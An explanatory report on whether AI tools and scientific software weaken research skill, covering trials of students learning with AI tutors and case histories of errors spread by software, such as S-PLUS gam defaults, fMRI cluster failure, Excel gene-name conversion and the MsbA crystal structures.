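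A similar trial on doctoral students would be difficult because researchers would have to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* cites accounts of how doctoral researchers use AI and concerns that it could weaken their skills, but its evidence of measured effects on learning comes from experiments with other students.

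### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

One of those experiments tested whether a differently designed tool would do less harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

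The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on the language model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

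Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. Exam scores were low, with the textbook group averaging 0.321 out of 1. Students with GPT Base scored 0.054 below that, or about 0.2 SD, which is a much smaller effect than the one among the engineers. Students with GPT Tutor scored an estimated 0.004 below the textbook group, with a margin of error ranging from about 9% lower to about 7% higher.

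Laptop distraction seems an unlikely cause of the worse exam results. The AI groups had laptops and the textbook group did not, but the students with GPT Tutor did no worse than the textbook group.

GPT Base was also often wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the team repeatedly sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If these mistakes had misled the students, they should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. The team found no clear sign of this for logical errors, which were far more common, and a weak sign for arithmetic errors. They concluded that the main cause of the harm was students using the tool as a "crutch".

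Today's more accurate models would largely have solved the problem if wrong answers had caused the damage to learning. But if the damage came from receiving answers at all, a model that is always right could harm learning just as much, and perhaps more, because its users would have no mistakes to notice.

The experiment shows that design can make a difference, but not which part of the design matters, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and advice. Other trials have changed the design or the instructions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners towards using the same AI tool differently. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. The other two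 found no clear gain.

In Turkey, even students who used the better tutor only did as well on the exam as classmates who had used a textbook. The tutor's users believed they had done significantly better, and users of GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less. A supervisor who judges a student by the quality of AI-assisted work, or by the student's confidence, could also overestimate how much the student has learned.

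### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and randomly chose half of them to be allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also somewhat better, although that difference was less certain.

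Part of the explanation may be that both groups spent the same amount of time, so using AI could not lead students to finish early, as it might at home. Students also used AI mainly to have concepts explained. Some had it do the work for them instead. Their first essays were rated 1.5 SD higher than those of students without AI, but a week later this advantage had gone. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to work that way.

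The tests also measured something different from what Shen and Tamkin measured. Learning how gene editing works mostly takes reading and understanding, which a patient explainer can help with. The students did not have to find the fault in an analysis. AI could help a doctoral student learn the facts of a new field while depriving her of practice in noticing when her own results are wrong.

Prior knowledge may affect what people learn from using an AI tool. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 experiment with patent lawyers, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. If the same is true in research, established scientists may learn from AI drafts and wrongly assume that their students do too.

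### Writing as a way of finding gaps

Scientists often discover that an argument is weak only when they try to write it down, since there is usually no equivalent of the error messages that code produces. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes drafting the aims page of a grant proposal. The logic seemed sound in the writer's head but doesn't work on paper, and after an hour of rearranging it the writer realises that the problem lies in the logic rather than the wording. If a language model had produced a fluent page from the same notes, the gap in the logic might have remained.

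According to one theory, much of what writers understand is implicit, and they cannot simply retrieve it from memory. Writing turns it into explicit claims that they can inspect. Requarth points to decades of research in which students who wrote about a subject learned more than those who only studied the same material.

He also presents the case against worrying. Perhaps expressing ideas in any form helps, so defending them at a laboratory meeting would work as well as writing, and a conversation with an AI system might too. Contractor and Reyes's trial lends this some support. With AI, undergraduates spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, yet they learned more. But the share spent writing fell by only about five percentage points, and the students were learning established facts, not developing their own arguments.

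A common compromise is to hand the tedious parts of writing to AI and keep the useful struggle. Requarth doubts that people can tell the two apart while they are struggling, because fatigue, a missing word and a gap in reasoning all feel much the same. He cites an experiment in which people learned to recognise painters' styles far better when different painters' works were mixed together than when they studied one painter at a time, yet 78% thought that studying one at a time had worked as well or better.

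Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, is more hopeful. Mol suggests that scientists ask themselves whether it is important to understand the answer to a question. If it is, they should tell the AI never to answer directly and to question them until they have worked out the answer. GPT Tutor worked similarly, but here the scientist has to decide when to use the AI this way. Requarth's objection applies to that decision. He also notes that in a 2021 experiment on AI advice, the designs that reduced over-reliance most, such as making people commit to an answer first, were the ones users liked least.

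His own graduate programme voted to ban AI from thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing it could not enforce the rule. He calls this a bet, because he found no direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who hand their writing to AI. Research on students supports the view that writing helps people learn. It is still a matter of opinion whether a scientist who stops drafting becomes worse at noticing gaps in an argument.

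### Time for harder problems

Many scientists welcome the loss of routine work. Rincon (2026), a critic of generative AI use, reports in *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI* that several senior colleagues in physics, mathematics and astronomy told him AI had improved their lives by freeing them from "tedious" coding and writing. The corresponding argument for trainees is that a student who no longer spends a week cleaning data can spend it on a harder question and will learn more from that.

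The argument depends on students spending the saved time on learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the mathematics problems that AI could easily do for them. According to Fan's summary, they then did worse on supervised retention tests and better on unsupervised ones. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss from using AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates who didn't use it did equally well in exams. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that the harm comes partly from stopping early.

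Doctoral students have more reason than schoolchildren to use the time these tools save them well, but the harder problems they move on to may depend on what the easier ones would have taught. A student who has never traced a strange average to its source is poorly prepared to judge a more ambitious analysis of the same data. Scientific American quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston on people who perform well with AI because they are "basically borrowing skills" from it. These people would need to borrow more to solve harder problems.

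None of these experiments tested the argument directly. A direct test would require giving some trainees an AI assistant for the routine work and harder problems to fill the time, having others do the routine work themselves, and later asking both groups, without AI, to find the errors in a finished analysis.

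## Statistical and simulation packages used without understanding

Decades before coding assistants appeared, scientists were running methods they had not programmed and often could not have. They used packages, which are programs that specialists write and distribute for everyone in a field. When scientists use a package without understanding how it works, the same error can end up in hundreds of papers.

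### How a default spreads an error

A specialist who turns a method into a program has to settle many details, such as how precise an answer must be before the program stops calculating. The specialist picks values that suit familiar data, and the program uses these defaults unless somebody changes them. Other scientists then run the program on their own data and may never see the defaults. If the results look reasonable, they publish them, and colleagues copy the procedure. Eventually somebody applies the package to data for which a default is wrong, but the output looks just as tidy.

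Independent mistakes partly cancel out across a field. If 20 laboratories each make an independent error of typically 20%, the average of their results will typically be off by only about 4.5% (20%/√20). If all 20 use a package whose default inflates results by 20%, the average is still 20% too high. Repeating a study with the same package reproduces the error, which makes the result look better confirmed. Tests for inconsistencies in published statistics would not find the error either, because the package computed all the numbers from the same wrong setting. Scripts shared between laboratories can spread errors the same way, but a package usually reaches far more people.

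### Deaths from air pollution

Epidemiologists estimate the immediate effect of air pollution by comparing a city's daily deaths with its daily pollution levels. Deaths also vary with the season and the weather, so the researchers have to separate these influences from the effect of pollution. From the mid-1990s many of them did this with a generalized additive model, which they fitted with a function called gam in the statistical package S-PLUS. In simplified form, the model is

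log(expected deaths) = *α* + *β* × pollution + *s*₁(temperature) + *s*₂(date),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are smooth curves that the program fits to the data, and *β* is the effect of pollution.

No formula gives the answer directly, so the program works in repeated rounds. In each round, it estimates one term, subtracts it from the data, and estimates the next term from what remains. By default, S-PLUS stopped when a round changed its measures of fit by less than 0.001, or after ten rounds. Pollution accounts for very little of the daily variation in deaths, so the change in overall fit could fall below that threshold while *β* was still changing.

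Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, measured the bias with simulated data. They generated 1,000 series of daily deaths in which each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised mortality by 0.51%. With the default settings, the gam function overestimated this effect by 36% on average, or by 42% with a different kind of smooth curve. With a convergence tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 iterations, the bias fell to 7% and 18% respectively. The relative error was largest when the true effect was small and when pollution closely followed the season and the weather, and air pollution studies often meet both conditions.

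The team reanalysed real data from the 90 largest cities in the United States. They had published an estimate of a 0.41% increase in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms. The same model with strict settings gave 0.27%, so the default settings had inflated the result by about half. A simpler model that does not need these rounds gave 0.21%. All three analyses gave strong evidence that pollution raises mortality.

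Dominici and colleagues discovered the fault in their own work while testing how much their results depended on the details of the model. Epidemiologists had already been using gam for more than half a decade, and relying on its defaults was "standard practice" in the field. Another group, led by Ramsay, found that gam could also understate the uncertainty of its estimates, as Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) explain in *New Problems for an Old Design*. The discovery delayed a review of the evidence on particles that the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing, according to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*.

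Anyone could have found the first fault by tightening the tolerance and running the program again, which Samet and colleagues say takes little extra computing time. The Johns Hopkins team had biostatisticians who understood the algorithm well enough to describe it line by line, so their mistake looks more like neglect than a lack of skill. Whether other users of gam could have diagnosed the problem is unknown.

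### False positives in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal related to blood flow in each. Researchers test every voxel for activity during a task. If they tested 40,000 voxels at the usual 5% level, about 2,000 would appear active by chance, so they must correct for the number of tests.

The most common correction works on clusters. The researcher first picks a threshold, such as *p* = 0.01, and keeps the voxels that pass it. The package then discards any clump of these voxels that is small enough to have arisen by chance. To work out what size that is, it needs a model of how similar the noise is at nearby points. The main packages used a Gaussian curve, in which the correlation between two points a distance *r* apart is

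*f*(*r*) = exp(−*r*² / 2*b*²),

where *b* sets the width of the curve. For a curve 8 mm wide at half its height, the correlation at 12 mm is only 0.002. In real scans the correlation fades much more slowly with distance, so noise produces large clumps more often than the packages allow for. The packages also treated the noise as equally smooth throughout the brain, which it is not.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested fMRI analysis packages in *Cluster failure* (2016), using scans of healthy people who lay in the scanner without a task. They made up a timetable of tasks and ran the standard analyses to find brain activity that followed it. They repeated this for many random groups of people, knowing that virtually anything the packages found would be false. A sound method should report at least one false cluster of activity in 5% of such analyses, but they reported rates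 of up to 70%.

Cox, Chen and colleagues object in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that this figure came from the worst of more than 3,000 test cases. Cox's group maintains AFNI, one of the three packages tested, along with SPM and FSL. By their summary of the same results, most standard methods gave false positives in 15 to 40% of analyses at a threshold of 0.01, and in 5 to 15% at 0.001. The rates at 0.01 are still far too high. None of these rates measures the share of published findings that are false. As Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out, most positives could still be true even with a 70% chance of at least one false positive.

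Eklund's team also found a programming error in AFNI that had gone unnoticed for 15 years. The faulty program simulated noise on a grid and smoothed it, but mishandled the edges, which made the minimum cluster size slightly too small. AFNI's developers corrected this in May 2015 and logged the change as "MINOR". Cox and colleagues estimate that the error had added less than 1 or 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.001 and less than 3 to 5 points at 0.01. At 0.01, the assumption about noise did more harm than the error, and it must have been in AFNI for at least as long, since the faulty program relied on it.

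Newspapers picked up a sentence in the 2016 paper that questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. Nichols regretted the number, and in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) he worked out a better one. He estimated that 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

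40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The journal first declined to print a correction, then agreed. Nichols's calculation also suggested that about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which is worse than using a flawed correction. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers had used the worst setting. It adds that large clusters with *p*-values far below 0.05 might well survive a reanalysis.

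The data behind Nichols's estimate include 480 studies from 2010 and 2011, sorted by package and threshold. Most of these studies used one of the three packages that Eklund's team tested.

| Package | Studies | Threshold of 0.01 or looser | Threshold of 0.001 or stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSL | 68 | 53 (78%) | 14 (21%) |
| AFNI | 57 | 18 (32%) | 15 (26%) |
| SPM | 298 | 28 (9%) | 222 (74%) |

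FSL's default threshold is 0.01. There is no obvious scientific reason why FSL users would have needed looser thresholds so much more often than SPM users, so most FSL users probably accepted the default.

Researchers can similarly apply a rule of thumb outside the conditions that justified it. Eklund's team tested a popular rule that accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at a threshold of 0.001, and it gave false positives in up to 90% of some analyses, according to the Stanford Center for Reproducible Neuroscience. Cox and colleagues trace the rule to an earlier paper that recommended a minimum of ten voxels at a threshold of 0.005, based on one group of 32 people. That study's voxels measured 3.5 by 3.5 by 5 mm, so ten filled about 610 cubic millimetres. The later rule kept the ten-voxel minimum but used voxels of 2 by 2 by 2 mm, so ten filled only 80 cubic millimetres.

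Some experts were not surprised. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) calls the failure at low thresholds "well known" and consistent with the theory behind the method. But even if specialists knew about it, the researchers who wrote a few thousand papers did not. Even a well-informed user would have struggled to measure the error, because that took a large collection of shared scans and tens of thousands of simulations.

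### Genes turned into dates

Microsoft Excel corrupts some gene names in ways that a user could notice without knowing any statistics. By default, it turns SEPT2 into "2-Sep" and MARCH1 into "1-Mar", and it reads some laboratory identifiers, such as 2310009E13, as very large numbers. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported that converted names were still appearing in the supplementary files of newly published papers.

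Some of the affected rows can no longer be matched to a gene, because MARCH1 and another gene, MARC1, both become the first of March. *Gene Updater* (2022) describes a tool that repairs converted names. Its developers tested it on files from papers published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 files that contained gene names (35%). The tool could repair 22 of the 28. The other six contained ambiguous March genes with no description to identify them. The sample is small and came through a website that tracks these errors, so the true rate may be lower, but the fault was still common 18 years after the first warning.

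Users did not change their habits, so the people who name genes eventually renamed the human and mouse genes whose names Excel was converting into dates. Genes in other species still have this problem. *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (2021) reports that when researchers loaded all the gene names of animals, plants, fungi and protists from a large database into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them, from 104 groups of organisms, into dates.

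A geneticist who sees "2-Sep" in a column of genes knows at once that something is wrong. The errors get through by neglect, because nobody reads a list of several thousand genes. They probably do less harm than the other faults described here, since losing a few genes from a long list seldom changes a paper's conclusion. But a researcher who later searches the list for one of the missing genes could be misled.

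### The flying ice cube

In molecular dynamics, a computer calculates in tiny time steps how atoms move under the forces between them. Temperature corresponds to the atoms' average kinetic energy, and it drifts during a simulation unless a routine called a thermostat controls it. The simplest thermostat, velocity rescaling, multiplies every atom's velocity by √(*T*₀/*T*), where *T* is the current temperature and *T*₀ is the target. The popular Berendsen thermostat makes the same correction more gradually.

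Both can slowly move energy from fast motions, mostly vibrations within molecules, to slow ones, including the drift and rotation of the whole system. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) describes the end state, known as the flying ice cube, in which the molecules have frozen and drift through space together.

The temperature reading does not reveal the fault, because the thermostat keeps the total kinetic energy at its target whatever form the energy takes. A basic law of physics does. According to the equipartition theorem, each independent direction in which an atom can move carries the same average kinetic energy at equilibrium, *kT*/2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A hundred freely moving atoms have 300 such directions, and the drift of the whole group accounts for three of them, so it should hold 1% of the kinetic energy. Suppose it held 60% instead.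 The other 297 directions would share the remaining 40%, and in a simulation set to 300 kelvin their real temperature would be

0.40 × 300 × (300/297) ≈ 121 kelvin.

The program would still display 300. A user can catch the error by calculating the energy of the drift separately or by watching an animation of the atoms.

*Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms* (2018) traces the fault to how these thermostats control total kinetic energy. In a real system at constant temperature, kinetic energy fluctuates. Simple rescaling and the Berendsen thermostat suppress or distort these fluctuations, which systematically shifts energy between kinds of motion. A newer thermostat also rescales velocities but draws its target energy from the correct distribution, and it obeys the equipartition theorem.

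The same paper found that use of the two faulty thermostats had kept growing since the effect became known. It also re-examined a highly cited study and concluded that its main result was entirely an artefact of the Berendsen thermostat. Equipartition is taught in undergraduate physics, so many of these users had presumably learned the principle that would have exposed the error but not thought to check a familiar program against it.

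### Codes that came to agree

These cases are a biased sample, because people write papers about packages that fail. Packages also prevent the sign and copying errors that people make in long calculations by hand, though nobody knows how many, and they make possible analyses that nobody could do by hand. Defaults can also spread corrections. When the makers of S-PLUS tightened the default tolerance of gam to 10⁻⁷ in version 6.1, every user who upgraded got the better setting without having to understand it.

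The best evidence that packages can be trusted comes from density-functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials from the distribution of their electrons. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 codes for the method, which more than 15,000 papers a year were using at the time. The codes solve the same equations with different numerical shortcuts, so any disagreement between them comes from the shortcuts or from mistakes.

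A team of 69 developers and expert users calculated how the energy *E* of 71 crystals, each made of a single element, changes with volume *V*. For each crystal, they measured the gap between two codes *a* and *b* as the typical distance between their energy curves, within 6% of the crystal's natural volume *V*₀:

Δ = √( ∫ [*E*ᵇ(*V*) − *E*ᵃ(*V*)]² d*V* / 0.12*V*₀ ),

with the integral running from 0.94*V*₀ to 1.06*V*₀. The most precise codes differed by at most 1 millielectronvolt (meV) per atom on average across the crystals. Careful laboratory measurements of copper, silver and gold differ from each other by about the same amount.

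This agreement was recent. One code, CASTEP, differed from the most precise codes by 6.5 meV with its 1998 description of the atoms and by 0.7 meV with the 2015 version. Lejaeghere and colleagues attribute the progress partly to the shift from small, personal codes to widely used packages, which pushed developers to be more precise. Specialists also have good reason to compare a package with its rivals when thousands of people use it, and few would go to that trouble for a program used in one laboratory.

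The comparison tested codes run by experts who had tuned each code's settings. Default settings could shift a result by a few meV per atom, more than the gap between the best codes. NSC's *Paper Highlight* (2016) notes that the codes agree given sufficient, "sometimes very high" convergence settings. The S-PLUS error came from the same kind of setting. The codes also shared one approximation of how electrons interact, so they would all agree on a wrong answer where that approximation is poor. A user still has to know when to tighten a setting and when the theory is unsuitable.

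### Why users trusted their software

Joppa, McInerny and colleagues (2013), in *Troubling trends in scientific software use*, asked more than 400 scientists who modelled species distributions why they had chosen their software. Such models use recorded sightings and environmental data to predict where a plant or animal can live. Joppa later summarised the answers in a magazine column.

| Reason for choosing the software | Share of respondents |
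|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers had validated it against other methods | nearly 30% |
| A close colleague recommended it | 18% |
| Personal recommendation | 9% |
| They had validated it against other methods themselves | 8% |
| The developer is well respected | 7% |

Among users of "click and run" packages with simple menus, 57% gave the first reason. Joppa considers this trust misplaced because a paper's reviewers rarely examine the code. That may be too harsh, since a published comparison with other methods is evidence about a package, and the comparison of density-functional codes would be a good reason to choose one of them. But such a comparison covers only the settings and kinds of data tested. The gam function, for example, worked well in many fields but failed on air pollution data.

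The survey recorded why modellers chose their software, not how skilled they were. A modeller who relied on a colleague's advice might have been able to test the program, and the 8% who gave their own validation as a main reason may not be the only ones who had tried to validate their software. Joppa writes that as a doctoral student in ecology he ran a program in a language he didn't know, after reading the paper that described the algorithm. He could have rewritten it in a familiar language, but saw no reason to until his supervisor objected. However, nearly 80% of respondents wanted to learn more software and programming skills, which suggests that many felt they lacked them.

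### Lost, or never learned

These cases offer little evidence of skill decay, though none of the studies tested anyone's unaided performance. For some of the methods, there was no manual skill to lose. Neuroscientists, for example, never worked out cluster sizes by hand before the packages arrived.

Packages can lower the expertise behind a field's results even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 20 laboratories have programmed a method and understand it well, and a package then lets another 180 use it without that understanding. The share of laboratories that could spot a wrong default setting falls from 100% to 10%, although the number is still 20. Testing each scientist before and after the package arrived would show no deskilling, but the average paper would have less expertise behind it.

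The field would lose skill in the next generation if students in the original 20 laboratories learned the method from the package instead of programming it themselves. The number of laboratories that can recognise a bad default might fall from 20 to very few. A fault like the one in gam could then last longer, because the people who found that one understood the algorithm.

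## Errors in research code inherited from others

Much of the code in a laboratory gets none of the scrutiny that a popular package gets. A doctoral student writes a script to convert an instrument's files into another format, uses it for a thesis and leaves. The next student finds it on a shared drive with a few comments in it, runs it on new data, gets numbers in the expected range and publishes them. By the time a third student needs the script, nobody in the laboratory can explain every line, but it seems reliable because earlier students used it for a thesis and a published paper.

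Past projects that ran without visible trouble are weaker evidence that an inherited script is correct than they seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newcomer sees a 20% chance of a serious fault in the script, and that such a fault would produce a visibly strange result in only one project out of 20. A faulty script would then get through ten projects unnoticed 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so ten projects without trouble should lower the newcomer's estimate only from 20% to about 13%.

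The most dangerous bugs in scientific code give plausible but wrong results, according to *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for finding them. Over half of researchers develop their own software, but they rarely have an expert to review it. There are an estimated 10,000 research software engineers for a research community of millions. The paper also cites a 2015 estimate that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis is almost certain to contain at least one error that alters its output, though many of these errors may be too small to matter.

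### Mirror-image proteins

Crystallographers work out the shape of a protein by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and measuring the brightness of the spots that appear. They use the spots to calculate a map of where the electrons are, then fit a model of the protein into the map. Brightness alone is not enough to calculate the map, so they often add heavy atoms such as mercury to the crystal. The spots come in pairs, and the heavy atoms make one spot in each pair slightly brighter than the other. Knowing which one is brighter helps them distinguish the true structure from its mirror image.

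Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used this method on MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. An in-house program that converted the brightness values for the next step swapped the two columns of paired values. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that this reversed the sign of every difference, so the map was a mirror image. The group then fitted a protein of normal handedness into it. Many helices ended up in roughly the right places, but the chain connected them wrongly and essentially every atom was in the wrong position.

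Jeffrey repeated the mistake on purpose with data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics were almost the same with the correct sign and the wrong one, so they could not have revealed the error. A sharp map would have revealed it by showing helices that wind to the left, since those in natural proteins wind to the right. The first MsbA map had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, which makes it very hard to see which way a helix winds.

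The free *R* factor was another warning. It measures how badly a model predicts diffraction spots that the researchers left out when fitting it, and for MsbA it was at the high end for maps of that resolution. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. This lowered the free *R* factor by 7 percentage points, but the gap between it and the ordinary *R* factor widened from 7 points to 11, a sign that the model was fitting noise. Jeffrey suspects that the group paid more attention to reaching a publishable value than to how well the model matched the map.

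The group published five papers on the faulty structures between 2001 and 2005, three of them in Science. It retracted those three in 2006 and the other two soon afterwards. In *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Gawrylewski reports that Kaspar Locher, a Swiss structural biologist, was not sure the field had ever had a retraction of this magnitude.

Locher had helped to expose the error. He and Roger Dawson had solved the structure of a related transporter, and it was incompatible with the MsbA structure. Chang investigated and found the swapped columns. An earlier clue was that the first structures of proteins in this family disagreed with one another, and Locher told The Scientist, in *A tale of two transporters*, that the MsbA structure had come as a surprise. As a skilled crystallographer, he could solve a structure independently and knew how similar related proteins should be.

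Chang told Jeffrey that the program's source code was unavailable, so nobody outside the group could have found the fault by reading it. The code has never been made public, according to *errors due to research software*, a list of cases that the computer scientist Daniel S. Katz maintains online. The list also mentions the crystallographer Brian Matthews, who questioned whether the swap fully explains the wrong structures.

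### Files in the wrong order

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy measures how the nuclei in a molecule respond to a magnetic field. Chemists express each response as a chemical shift, in parts per million (ppm), which depends on nearby atoms. To identify a compound, they can calculate the shifts expected for each candidate structure and see which set best matches the measurements.

A flexible molecule keeps changing between several shapes, called conformers, so the predicted shift is a weighted average:

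*δ* = Σ *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−*G*ᵢ/*RT*) / Σⱼ exp(−*G*ⱼ/*RT*).

Here *δ*ᵢ is the shift of conformer *i*, *G*ᵢ is its free energy, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. Low-energy conformers are more common, so they are given more weight.

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts that automate this calculation. The scripts take the energies from one set of files and the shifts from another, and match them by list position. This works only if the computer lists both sets in the same order; otherwise, a conformer gets another conformer's weight.

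Suppose a molecule spends 80% of its time in a shape with a shift of 70 ppm and 20% in a shape with a shift of 71 ppm. The correct average is 70.2 ppm, but if the script mixes up the two energies, it returns 70.8 ppm. A chemist could easily mistake the 0.6 ppm error for the ordinary imprecision of such calculations.

Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports that Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, found the fault in 2019 while checking earlier results from Philip Williams's laboratory. The laboratory had extracted compounds from cyanobacteria, and each compound had eight possible spatial arrangements that are hard to tell apart by NMR. Luo's calculated shifts did not match the laboratory's earlier ones. When students ran the same script on their own computers, they found that the results depended on the operating system. According to ChemistryViews,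 the results were correct on Windows 10 but wrong on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and on one of two versions of macOS.

Luo needed no special programming knowledge to notice the problem. He repeated a calculation that already had an answer and did not dismiss a small mismatch. His supervisor, Rui Sun, then used programming skill to trace the fault and make the script sort the files. An experienced programmer might have spotted the fault sooner, since Python's documentation warns that the order of files may vary. One of the scripts' authors commented that the operating system had handled the sorting when he wrote them. The mailing-list post *Bug In Python Script May Have Affected Hundreds Of Studies* objects that this was never guaranteed on Linux.

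By then 158 papers had cited the scripts. Not all of them had used the code, and nobody knows how many reached a wrong conclusion, because chemists rarely report which operating system they used. In Williams's case the error was less than 1 ppm, but Chemistry World points out that it could be larger for other molecules. The scripts had been public for five years, so any user could have read them.

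### One model of water, two results

The third error was in code that its author was still using. People who had his published results but not his code were unable to explain the results for years.

Very pure water can stay liquid far below its freezing point. Some theorists think that such supercooled water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. To test this in a simulation, researchers calculate the free energy at each density, and each dip in the curve is a separate phase. A group at Princeton University led by Pablo Debenedetti found two liquid dips. Using the same model of the water molecule, Limmer and Chandler (2011) found only one liquid dip in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*. They argued that Princeton's second liquid was ice that had not finished forming.

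The Berkeley pair used a method called hybrid Monte Carlo. The program gives the molecules random velocities, lets them move for a short time, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement with probability

min[1, exp(−(Δ*K* + Δ*U*)/*kT*)],

where Δ*K* and Δ*U* are the changes in kinetic and potential energy and *k* is again Boltzmann's constant. This rule is valid only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that molecules have at temperature *T*. The Berkeley code instead picked pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms, without allowing properly for the fact that the molecules in this model are rigid.

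Palmer, Poole and colleagues report in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water* that, at a target of 300 kelvin, the molecules started out moving through space as if they were at about 597 kelvin and rotating as if they were at about 3. A rigid water molecule can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so the two temperatures average to 300 kelvin, and the total kinetic energy would have looked right. The flying ice cube artifact goes unnoticed for the same reason. The simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees too hot, and at that temperature the two liquids merge into one.

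Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes how the seven-year disagreement ended. The Princeton group repeated its calculation with half a dozen methods and kept finding two liquids. This showed that one of the groups was probably wrong, but many physicists trusted Chandler, who had the greater reputation. Jeremy Palmer, who had joined the Princeton group to speed up its code, suggested at a conference in 2013 that the Berkeley code had a bug. The Princeton group asked for the code that year but received a working version only in 2016, after Chandler had written in Nature that the scripts were available on request. Limmer says he was always willing to share the code but had nobody to help him prepare it for outsiders.

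Palmer took about a week to find three or four places where a bug might be, and he and his colleagues spent a few months testing them. Reading the code did matter here, but Palmer already knew what the answer should be and where people tend to make mistakes. The tests came from statistical mechanics. For example, the average energy should match theory, and the molecules' rotation should give the same temperature as their movement through space. According to the conference talk *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), three such checks detect the errors easily. When Palmer's team replaced the velocity step with the standard one, the second liquid appeared.

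Limmer still defends the work, arguing that nothing in principle requires a simulation to set its velocities in one particular way. Palmer and his co-authors agree, but reply that drawing them from another distribution also requires changing the acceptance rule, which the Berkeley code did not do. Palmer's group is a party to the dispute, but other groups have since confirmed the Princeton result for this model. Only experiments can show whether real water has two liquid forms.

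Palmer complained that nobody could have reconstructed the algorithm from the Berkeley paper. The step that mattered was written down only in the code.

### How people find the faults

In each case, a scientist had an independent answer that disagreed with the code's, and someone then looked for the fault. Three famous cases could be unrepresentative, so Katz's list is a useful check. It quotes 14 notices for papers that their authors or journals withdrew between 2010 and 2019 because of errors in code or software use. Most of the quoted passages describe the fault but not how anyone noticed it, though three include what the authors were doing at the time.

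| Subject of the withdrawn paper | What the authors were doing | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Brain networks in children with attention disorders | Analysing data from a different study | A script that rearranged another program's output had put some data in the wrong places |
| Brain anatomy and autism | Trying to replicate their result | A function gave a different kind of probability depending on whether the user supplied the true answers |
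| Heart disease in kidney patients | Carrying out further analyses | The program that merged their data did not work correctly |

None of the three mentions a routine review of the code. They support the pattern, but they are few, and people add cases to the list as they hear of them. One of the other notices describes an error that a simple count should have exposed. In a study of blood-pressure guidelines, a faulty file merge produced 24,989 participants instead of 10,198.

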